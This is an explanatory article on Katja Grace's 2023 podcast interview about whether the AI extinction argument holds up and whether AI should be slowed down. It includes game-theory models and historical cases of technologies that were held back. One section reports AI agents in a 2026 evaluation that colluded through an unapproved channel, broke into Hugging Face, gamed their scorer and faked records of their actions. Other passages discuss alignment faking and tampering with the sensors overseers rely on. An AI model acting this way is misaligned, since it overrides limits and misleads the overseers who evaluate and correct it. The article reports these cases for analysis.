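# Katja Grace on Hear This Idea (2023): the case for AI risk, slowing AI down, and what AI researchers expect

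## What is this episode, and who is Katja Grace?

Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* is a podcast interview of about 100 minutes with Katja Grace, who researches how advanced artificial intelligence might change the world. The hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, released it as episode 65 on 10 June 2023 and put a full transcript on the show's site. They asked her whether the argument that AI could end humanity holds up, and whether people should try to slow AI down. She finds gaps at every main step of the argument but still worries about its conclusion, and she thinks slowing down deserves serious thought.

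In its simplest version, the argument is that people build machines smarter than themselves, the machines pursue aims that people do not share, and the machines get their way. Readers need some vocabulary to follow the argument.

*Existential risk*, which the hosts shorten to "x-risk", is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of all people would not count, because the survivors could rebuild.

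*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users want. For example, a customer-service program trained to close complaints quickly is misaligned if it learns to close them without solving the problems.

A *goal-directed system*, or agent, chooses its actions to bring about particular outcomes in the world. Grace's example is an assistant that arranges an appointment by checking the calendar, working out what else is going on and calling the other person. A spelling checker doesn't choose actions in this way. Systems can be more or less goal-directed, and much of the interview is about how goal-directed future systems will be and what degree would be dangerous.

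### Grace and AI Impacts

Grace told the hosts that more than ten years earlier she had been looking for the most important problem to work on. She was considering aid to poor countries, and perhaps sustainability, when she ran into people who said she should worry about AI instead. She has been trying ever since, with many detours, to state their arguments clearly and decide whether they are any good.

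Grace trained in philosophy, economics and human ecology. She is best known for surveys that ask AI researchers what they expect from their own field. The paper on the first survey became one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. According to her personal site, *Katja Grace*, she was also on Time magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project she started in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. According to AI Impacts, the project grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument, and the founders turned to AI when they noticed how little anyone had researched or written down about it, given how many decisions depended on it. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, though Grace calls the two "pretty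 separate". AI Impacts has always been small. In October 2023 its wiki listed four full-time staff, but its site now lists all four as past contributors and Grace as the only researcher.

AI Impacts tries to work out when AI will reach human level, how fast it will be improving at that point, how much warning people will get, and whether such systems will pursue goals of their own. Nobody can look up the answers, so the staff divide each question into smaller and smaller ones until they reach ones they can answer from records. In July 2021, Grace told the podcaster Daniel Filan how the team worked, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. They kept a spreadsheet of every project anyone had thought of, each member scored the entries, and then they argued about the ones they disagreed on.

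She gave Filan chess as an example of why the checking matters. Chess programs played at roughly amateur level almost from the start and took something like fifty years to beat everybody, whereas people often say that AI slowly reaches the level of a mediocre human and then quickly passes the best ones. She had not gone through other skills systematically, but it seemed to her that slow progress through the human range was common. She also gave a more personal reason for the project's emphasis on history, which is that she has no background in machine learning and so is less well placed to run technical studies.

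### What a cotton gin has to do with it

In both interviews, Grace uses the example of the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. Popular accounts credit Eli Whitney's 1793 gin with transforming the economy of the American South, so it is a natural candidate for a sudden jump in technological progress.

For *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, AI Impacts gathered old claims about how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, judged which were credible, and calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record was worth. For example, if output had been growing by 4 percent a year, a machine that suddenly raised it by half would count as a jump of about ten years.

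Whitney's gin was a jump of 10 to 25 years, which is modest compared with its reputation. The jump may have been even smaller by the measures growers cared about. The new gin damaged the fibre. Cotton production was already rising fast before 1793 and kept to much the same path afterwards, and some growers still used the older foot-powered gin sixty years later. But Whitney's machine could handle an easier-to-grow kind of cotton that earlier gins struggled with, and most plantations had one of the new gins within five years.

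The number is uncertain because most of the figures are second-hand or third-hand claims from the 1700s. Two earlier gins, from 1747 and 1788, also count as leaps of more than a thousand years each under the same method, and the team thought these could easily reflect gaps in the records.

The gin was one case in a wider search. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly pushed some measure more than a century ahead of its past course. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

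The list also includes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships on this route until one had the range to reach the other side. That plane crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so steady improvement in speed led to a sudden jump once range passed a threshold. AI could plausibly surprise people in the same way, with gradual gains making little difference in some job until the system can do all of it.

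AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten large jumps among 37 trends. The team began by looking for likely examples of jumps, so the sample leans towards them and the rate shouldn't be applied to technology in general. Grace told Filan that this sort of finding, such as data about cotton gins, mostly helps people who are working on the big questions themselves. Others had told her that a different page was particularly useful. It lists arguments for expecting very fast progress around human level, with objections to each. The first half of the podcast covers her essay on AI risk, which applies the same format to a bigger question.

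AI Impacts has also tried fiction, through its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The project holds that an abstract view of the future, whether that AI will kill everyone or that things will turn out fine, ought to have at least one concrete story that fits it. Participants draft a history of the coming years, ask others what seems unrealistic, and revise, repeating this until few objections remain. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives examples of objections, such as asking whether the US government would step in at that point, or why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build AI agents. This criticism was what tested the stories, but Grace told Moorhouse and Righetti that workshop participants often got absorbed in the writing and never produced much of it.

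### Spring 2023

The interview came out in the middle of an argument that had suddenly become public. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Grace signed this *pause letter*. (The institute has also been one of AI Impacts' funders.)

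On 30 May hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A day later Time published Grace's article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, in which she disputed the idea that each developer has to hurry because the others will. Moorhouse mentions the article in his introduction. Nobody mentions the extinction statement, perhaps because the three of them recorded the conversation before it appeared.

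The episode is from 2023, so when Grace and the hosts talk about "current systems" they mean ChatGPT and GPT-4. Several of her more hopeful remarks rely on how those models behaved.

### How the conversation runs

After a few minutes on AI Impacts, the hosts spend about 45 minutes on the case for AI risk. They follow Grace's October 2022 essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which examines in turn whether very capable systems will be goal-directed, whether their goals will be bad for people, and whether such systems could overpower humanity. Grace said she wrote it partly to see what objections it drew before she wrote the arguments up properly for the AI Impacts wiki, and that she still hadn't finished the wiki pages. She referred listeners to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for a careful statement of the case.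 She returned to the task in August 2024 with *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a post on the AI Impacts blog written with Nathan Young.

The next 37 minutes or so are about slowing AI down, and the questions draw on *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace published it on 22 December 2022, three months before the pause letter, so the hosts could ask how her thinking had held up now that somebody had made a concrete proposal.

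The last quarter of an hour is looser, covering George Saunders's essays, the name of her blog (World Spirit Sock Puppet) and a couple of analogies people use when they talk about AI. Her response to one of these analogies shows how she works. People sometimes say that a superhuman AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants, because ants are too small and useless. Grace thinks ants could do plenty of valuable work, such as cleaning, surveillance and moving small things, and that the main obstacle to hiring them is that nobody can talk to them. She adds that an AI might well kill people rather than trade with them, but she doesn't think the ant analogy is a reason to expect this.

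The transcript contains no discussion of the researcher surveys, only a passing remark from Moorhouse about polls of the general public. This omission is easy to overlook because Grace does discuss the surveys in several interviews with similar titles. She discussed the first survey with Filan in 2021. Two interviews from 2024, Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) and the Consistently Candid podcast's *Katja Grace on the AI Impacts survey* (2024), cover the surveys as well as the arguments about risk and the case for slowing down.

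This episode is most easily confused with Grace's September 2022 conversation with Michaël Trazzi on his podcast The Inside View. That conversation also covers slowing AI down, the arms race comparison and the survey she had just completed, but it predates both of the essays that Moorhouse and Righetti ask about. Her estimate of the chance that AI destroys the world also differs between the two, so it helps to say which conversation a quoted figure comes from. She told Trazzi it was something like 7 percent, while on Hear This Idea she recalled a rough calculation that had come out at 19 percent and said her estimate might have risen since.

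The surveys are still relevant to what she says in this episode. She cites their results in the essay on slowing down and opens the Time article with one of them. A proposal to hold back a valuable technology sounds far less eccentric if many of the people building it see a real chance of disaster, and the surveys are her main evidence that they do.

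## Does the argument that AI could end humanity hold up?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that if people build AI systems more capable than the most capable human, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. The second is that these systems' goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. The third is that if most of the systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it. Grace then lists the gaps she sees in each claim, and for most of them she sketches what the world would look like if the gap mattered. She warns that a gap is not a refutation, and that someone may already have addressed it in work she hasn't read.

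Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They think earlier work addresses most of the gaps, or that the gaps disappear when the argument is stated slightly differently.

### Will capable AI have goals?

Grace expects AI systems to have goals mainly because goals are useful. A goal-directed system can do its own planning, while someone with a set of tools still has to decide what to do with each one. Training might also produce goals that nobody intended. A system with conflicting goals has some reason to make them consistent, since otherwise it works against itself.

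Grace doubts that these pressures lead to *utility maximization*, the dangerous kind of goal-directedness. A utility maximizer always chooses whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, given what it believes. It has a reason to control nearly everything, because nearly everything could help raise that score. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but both projects need energy, so they would probably still compete for it.

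No physical system can do all the calculation that full maximization requires. Real systems fall somewhere between a thermostat and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Grace suspects that a lot of useful work needs only systems near the thermostat end. A machine could tidy a house using a huge collection of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without anything in it pushing it to look for cleverer methods.

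On Hear This Idea, Righetti compared telling an AI to maximize the number of paperclips with telling it to act like a really smart CEO of a paperclip company. The AI acting as a CEO would still get plenty of paperclips made, by roughly sensible means. Grace liked the example but pointed out that CEOs do sometimes sit down and think about how to maximize something. She added that employers often don't want maximizers. They want people who know their role, stick to it and don't mess around with the rest of the company.

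Moorhouse objected that systems with long-run goals should eventually outlast the others. Grace agreed that this selection effect exists, but said nobody has shown that it is stronger than all the other influences. She pointed out that the world is full of cows because people like to eat them, although the same argument might lead you to expect animals with long-term goals to take over.

Jenner and Treutlein make their case without assuming that AI systems maximize anything. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and they consider how hard the objective is. Driving a car across town requires no strange plans, but nobody alive can prevent all disease. A system that did so would have to find new methods, and they expect most of those to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives much harder, as when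 a candidate has to win an election against a campaign with its own powerful AI.

This is a good answer to the example of the house-tidying machine, because it makes the danger depend on what people ask for, regardless of how the system works inside. It is less convincing for objectives that are difficult but not competitive. Proving a hard mathematical theorem, for example, may take a new idea but doesn't require influence over anyone.

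### Would the goals be bad?

Grace told the hosts that she feels most hopeful about this part of the argument. The traditional worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, who argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If you listed everything people care about except avoiding boredom, the best future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

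Grace thinks systems trained on examples don't make this kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but the image generators of 2022 almost never did. She posted eight generated faces without picking out the good ones, and the worst failure she could recall was a person whose face was neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory would also leave things out, but a system that learns them from many examples might get even the subtle parts right. In the interview she compared this to a genie that has watched you have a good trip to the cafe many times and then does it again.

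She also doubts that an AI whose values differed slightly from human values would be a disaster. People's values differ, and the same person could reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went, so human values span a range. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than leaving it to some other person.

Commenters on the essay pointed out that producing a typical face is different from producing the most face-like image possible. The image that a face-recognizing program scores highest doesn't look like a face. Grace said she was somewhat confused by this objection, because people would presumably use whichever version gave them normal faces. Righetti suggested that the worry was about a system that escapes and maximizes on its own, and Grace agreed that this would be concerning.

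Jenner and Treutlein give a sharper version. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance to copy, so a developer who wants it has to optimize for some measure of success, and errors in that measure then matter. They accept that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Suppose *U* is the true value of an outcome, *U′* is the value the system has learned, and the two never differ by more than ε. The outcome with the highest *U′* is then at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the system can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε.

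They worry about a measure that is right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few unusual ones. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. People see good readings and approve, so training on their approval rewards tampering as much as real success. This describes the danger better than the example of a face with a missing nose, and the generated faces don't address it.

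A system could also understand exactly what people value without caring about it. In the scenario that worries many researchers, a half-trained system realizes it is being trained and behaves well to preserve its own, different goals. Grace wasn't sure this strategy makes sense for the system. Training changes it whether or not people like what it does, so good behavior leads to one set of small changes instead of another, and the system would need to understand its own workings to know which set to prefer. Training might also alter goals that no longer affect its behavior. But she said that pleasing the trainers might end the training sooner, and that she didn't know the details well enough to comment with authority. Jenner and Treutlein expect that, without specific countermeasures, training will often produce goals other than the intended ones.

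The risk also depends on how far ahead an AI's goals reach. Someone who only cares about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't go off to gather resources. Grace sees little economic demand for AI that plans a century ahead. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years are enough if an AI could take over within a year.

### Would they get their way?

Grace thinks the answer depends on how much *cognitive labor*, or thinking work, goes toward each set of goals. Until now, every person has had a roughly fixed amount of it. Advanced AI adds a great deal more, but a misaligned system doesn't automatically get most of it. There may be few such systems, people will have AI tools of their own, and a system that has to be useful to keep running must spend most of its thinking on the work people give it.

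She also thinks people overrate individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is better off because millions of people worked things out and shared them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would therefore be more like one extraordinary colleague than a rival civilization. Grace concedes that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, which would restore much of the danger.

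Jenner and Treutlein worry about later AI systems more than the first slightly superhuman one. They argue that developers will keep building more capable systems, which will at some point be able to overpower humanity. Moorhouse raised a similar point in the interview, along with the possibility that defenses improve at the same rate. Grace said such defenses needn't be a permanent solution, as long as people can find another one in the next round. Whether they can depends on how long each round lasts. Her essay gives no strong reason to expect an explosion of capability around human level, though she told the hosts that very fast self-improvement was "a pretty real concern".

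Grace objects that the argument as a whole proves too much. If you replace "AI system" with "corporation", most of it still seems to work. Corporations pursue profit, profit isn't the same as human welfare, and a corporation can do many things that no individual can. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. She offers one gloomy reply, that they are doing so slowly and AI will speed them up. Jenner and Treutlein say that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else, because it consists of relatively few people, who want different things and are hard to coordinate.

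They are probably right about corporations, but Grace had already answered that point in the essay. If corporations are safe because they are made of people, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI needs to say so. The argument then applies only to systems that can grow and coordinate in ways corporations can't, which makes it narrower and easier to check.

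Some people argue that trained AI will stray from its purpose, just as humans, whom evolution trained to spread their genes, invented contraception. Grace replies that selection in the broadest sense favors whatever keeps existing, and that humans care surprisingly much about continuing to exist. As with her point about ants, which nobody can talk to, she means this as a warning about careless analogies and draws no conclusion from it about whether AI is safe.

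### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2023, Grace told the hosts that language models probably don't have goals. She said that when one acts like an agent, it is playing the part of one, mostly in the text it writes. Models of the time worked better when people prompted them to write out their reasoning, which suggested to her that they would struggle to maintain a separate, hidden train of thought.

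Events in July 2026 tested both halves of that remark. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents when many of them began cheating together, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

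The agents are hard to describe as having no goals, because they kept working toward an outcome for days and found new routes to it when the obvious ones failed. Grace's house-tidying machine wouldn't do that. Even if the agents were playing a part, that makes little difference to the company whose systems they broke into.

The goal was small, though. It came from the test, and the investigators found no plan to gain lasting power. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that Greenblatt works for, notes that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the cheating agents impossible tasks, which put unusual pressure on them to cheat. The cheating agents were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Grace's point about cognitive labor is somewhat reassuring here, but the agents' ability to organize is worrying. Carlsmith (2021) had suggested in *Is Power-Seeking AI an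 Existential Risk?* that copies of an AI system might coordinate far better than groups of people do.

The half about reasoning aloud held up better. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning, so they could read why agents had joined in. More than 7 percent of the transcripts also contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. But the transcripts can't rule out reasoning that the agents never wrote down, and nearly all the data came from a single week.

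Incidents like this don't show how common such behavior is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 known cases of agents knowingly acting against what users wanted, 25 of which involve both overstepping and some deception, but it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Putting a number on it

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so people who estimate the risk usually divide the path to catastrophe into steps and guess how likely each one is. Carlsmith uses six steps. He estimates each one's probability assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, so he can multiply the estimates. The last two columns of the table raise each of his first five estimates by ten percentage points.

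| Claim about the years to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | Raised estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 68% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 50% | 34% |
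| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 13% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 12% |

Each change looks modest on its own, but together they more than double the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for every step, his answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he said his central figure varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

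People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step in this method tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the 40 percent for humanity losing power applies to a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and people haven't fixed the problem. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound for this kind of risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims were false. For someone in 2026 who takes both the technology and the incentives to build it for granted, the other four estimates multiply to just under 10 percent.

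Grace ended her essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but said she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Asked on Hear This Idea why she still worried, she said none of her counterarguments was decisive. Her estimate of a 19 percent chance of the world being destroyed came from the last time she had "calculated things somewhat and guessed somewhat", and she acknowledged that any increase in her estimate since then could just be visceral fear.

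Her reasons for going higher concerned how people behave. She usually asks whether humanity could succeed if everyone tried to make things go well, but after looking at Twitter she had begun to wonder how many would try to cause destruction for entertainment. COVID had surprised her too. In the abstract, she would have expected everyone in a pandemic to be wearing excellent masks by the second day, but many people took years to get beyond basic ones. She suspected that details like this make things worse on average and that she wasn't allowing for them enough.

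Carlsmith's calculation doesn't cover some of this, since it leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power. AI Impacts later listed that danger as a separate argument, along with the objection that the same argument applies to anything that makes people more powerful. Grace hasn't dropped the main argument. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), she recommended a podcast version of her case for AI risk and said she was still putting off writing a short account herself.

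Her 19 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with her December 2022 essay on slowing AI down, where she wrote that about half of the researchers she had surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. The median answer in that year's survey was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The 7 percent she had given Trazzi that September fits her remark well. She may have raised her estimate afterwards, but she didn't tell Moorhouse and Righetti when she had made the calculation or what went into it.

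## Should AI be slowed down, and could it be?

Even a 7 percent chance of catastrophe is a good reason to want more time, but in 2022 few of the people worried about AI were trying to gain it. Grace says people around her had spent fifteen years on a plan to design a perfectly good superhuman AI before anyone built a bad one. When that proved hard, they still thought asking people not to build dangerous AI was hopelessly ambitious.

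Grace is unsure whether any attempt to slow AI in the near future is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses yes. She is more confident that slowing AI deserves serious thought, and that people shouldn't hold it to a stricter standard than technical alignment work, where they respond to enormous difficulties with enormous efforts. She sounded firmer by May 2024, when she wrote on the AI Impacts blog that it seemed worth trying to slow AI development to avoid extinction.

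Grace counts three things as slowing AI down. Progress could become slower in general, for example because funding fell. People and money could move from riskier work, such as very large models, to something else. Researchers could also stop a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which might mean forever for systems that nobody can make safe. Someone who opposes any ban on AI could still support some of these.

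Grace told Hear This Idea that if something might kill you, it's good to have longer to find a way out. Safety research and policy work continue in the meantime. A year's delay gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be useful for the delay to help. Relations between governments change, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to several more. Slower releases also give people a chance to notice problems before the next system arrives.

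Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports speeding AI up because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. Grace takes this drawback seriously, but thinks narrower AI systems aimed at medicine could provide a good part of the benefit.

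About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. Even if getting advanced AI a year sooner would save all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Whether a delay would be better for people alive today therefore depends on how much it reduced the risk.

### Is it an arms race?

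The most common objection is that if careful people slow down, someone less careful will get there first. Grace examines it with a game between two players who each decide whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. This is an ordinary arms race, where each player does better by building, whether or not the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built.

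Grace then adds a chance, *p*, that building destroys everything and both players lose ten units. A lone builder gains nine units if the world survives and loses eleven if it doesn't, for an average of 9 − 20*p*. The table shows your average payoff in each case.

| Your choice | The other side doesn't build | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

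If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when the risk, *p*, is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, that threshold rises to 90 percent. So whatever the other player does, it is best to build when *p* is below 45 percent and to hold back when it is above 90 percent. Between those values, the best choice is to do what the other player does, so two players who trust each other can both safely hold back.

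Grace's estimate of 19 percent falls in the range where you always build. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival, and she says the numbers are made up. If extinction means losing *E* units instead of ten, a lone builder's average payoff is 9 − (10 + *E*)*p*. At 19 percent, this is negative once *E* is more than about 37. So anyone who thinks extinction is at least four times as bad as losing to a rival has no reason to start building while the other side holds back.

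Raising *E* makes no difference if the other side is already building. You face the same risk of extinction whether or not you join in, so the threshold stays at 90 percent. Much of the arms race argument therefore still holds, but this result assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If the risk starts at 19 percent and extinction is a loss of 100 units, joining becomes a mistake once it adds about 7 percentage points to the risk. If the loss is 1,000 units, adding less than one point is enough.

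In her Time article, Grace lists this added danger among the factors that determine what kind of game AI is, along with how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

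People often reply that AI companies are obviously racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that racing may not be in their interest. If chess champions play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, it isn't really a chess tournament. She compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Whether racing is in the companies' interest matters when they use the race to justify risks to everyone else. Her argument doesn't fully answer the arms race objection, though, because a rival who mistakenly builds AI can still leave you worse off if you don't build it.

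### Helping a rival to be safe

Friends told Grace that the simple game left out their main reason for racing. They argued that if there is some hope of surviving and the other side has worse values, a great deal depends on who wins. She built a spreadsheet to test this argument. In her main model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. Capabilities work improves a player's chance of finishing first, while safety work makes its own AI safer and, to a lesser extent, its rival's.

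In Grace's spreadsheet example, you should put everything into safety, even though the assumptions seem to favor racing. AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival is putting everything into capabilities. Even with a safe AI, the rival has a 5 percent chance of ending up with a poor outcome, whereas you would reliably get the best one. If you switch entirely to safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of your safety work.

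A rough calculation shows why, assuming that only the best outcome counts as success and that getting halfway to full safety halves the danger. If both sides race, the success rate is 86 percent when you win and about 82 percent when the rival wins, for an average of 84 percent. If you work only on safety, the rival always wins, but the danger falls from 14 to 7 percent. After allowing for the rival's 5 percent chance of wasting a safe AI, the success rate is about 88 percent.

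Small changes can reverse the answer. In this rough version, racing beats working only on safety if the rival gets less than about a sixth of the benefit of your safety work, or if the rival's chance of wasting a safe AI is above about 14 percent. Someone who deeply distrusts the Chinese government, for example, may well put that chance higher. Grace also told Hear This Idea that a rival who doesn't know how to make AI safe might be too scared to build it, so sharing the method could remove a reason to hold back. She calls her models flawed and claims only that they make it unclear whether going faster is wise.

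### Technologies people have held back

Grace disputes the common view that technology can't be slowed when there is money in it. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear energy, gene drives, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid them. A scientist in China went to prison for producing gene-edited babies.

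Even when nobody objects to a technology, the incentives to develop it can be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

The case Grace described in most detail on Hear This Idea was the 1970s moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering. Some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Then someone realized that if the altered bacteria could cause cancer, they might also spread from person to person. Scientists called for a halt to this kind of research. Many of their colleagues opposed it, and one compared science to going into the jungle, where sometimes the tiger eats you, but the halt held.

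The scientists then met at Asilomar in California and sorted experiments into classes. They set precautions for each class, including a rule against sucking up samples by mouth, and Grace thinks they banned the most dangerous class altogether. She isn't sure how dangerous any of the experiments were. The episode shows that researchers can pause their work and agree on rules, but it is a better model for AI in 2012 than in 2026, because the scientists had far less money at stake than AI companies do now. Grace thinks it's easier to slow a technology down before particular people expect to get rich from it the following year.

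Her other examples also have limits. Concern about nuclear technology held back power stations far more than it held back the superpowers' arsenals, which grew to tens of thousands of warheads. If AI followed that path, the public might lose useful products while armies kept the dangerous systems. For most of the technologies on her list, it was also enough to slow development in most places, but a single determined AI developer might cause a catastrophe.

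Grace thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People around the world avoid eating sand without any treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop people. But developers face a series of choices, not a single one between safety and death. Each slightly better model has so far been useful to its makers, and nobody knows which one would be too dangerous, so a company can agree with Grace about the eventual danger and still build the next model.

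She also made what she called "a wild proposal", that the United States should slow down a lot on its own. Diplomats usually offer to hold back if the other side does too, which implies that rushing ahead would otherwise be worthwhile. By stopping alone, the United States would give up a lot to signal to China that Americans really believe in the danger, and China might then start to worry too. In the simple game, this would work if it raised China's estimate of *p* enough that building alone no longer seemed worthwhile. But a larger sacrifice isn't necessarily more convincing, and if the estimate didn't rise enough, China could go ahead with one less competitor.

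### Are people easy to persuade?

Slowing AI through public opinion or law requires many people to accept that the danger is real. Grace thinks people are easier to convince than her colleagues believe. A makeup artist at Sephora gave her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago was just as keen to talk about the subject. She guessed that the most stubborn sceptics move in the same intellectual circles as the people worried about AI, where someone's position on the question is part of their social identity.

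In 2024 she and Nathan Young tested part of this in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, which they called a "casual little survey" on the AI Impacts blog. They asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power, showed them an argument, and asked again. Roughly 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by little more than one percentage point. In an earlier, much smaller round that also included counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

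So a short argument doesn't persuade many people, at least not right away. That fits Grace's observation that many strangers were already worried, but not her hope that a good written case could change many minds. A public campaign would also meet counterarguments. She may still be right that repeated news about AI changes more minds than any single argument, but a survey like this can't test that.

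Grace also guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. By September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, was asking for something close to that. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and that governments would make international coordination a top priority.

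### Ways a slowdown could backfire

In his 2022 post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander collected reasons why people worried about AI weren't trying to slow it down. One was that careful developers would be the most likely to listen to calls to slow down, so careless ones would take the lead. When Michaël Trazzi presented part of his interview with Grace as a reply to this post, Alexander said he wasn't sure she disagreed with him, because he had been surveying other people's views and hadn't meant to argue against slowing down.

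Grace argued that careful, well-meaning developers help only if they know how to make AI safe. Some people want the leading company to keep a large lead so that it can pause just before AI becomes dangerous. She doubted that a company on the verge of enormous power would choose the right moment to stop, or stop for long. Her argument is weaker if the main safety methods exist but take time and money, because a careful developer might use them when a careless one wouldn't.

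Alexander also reported a worry that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends at AI companies. Grace thinks this gets the morality backwards, since AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and have no right to endanger it. She grants that they might still retaliate, but thinks people should then call the problem fear of punishment rather than disloyalty. She adds that someone outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.

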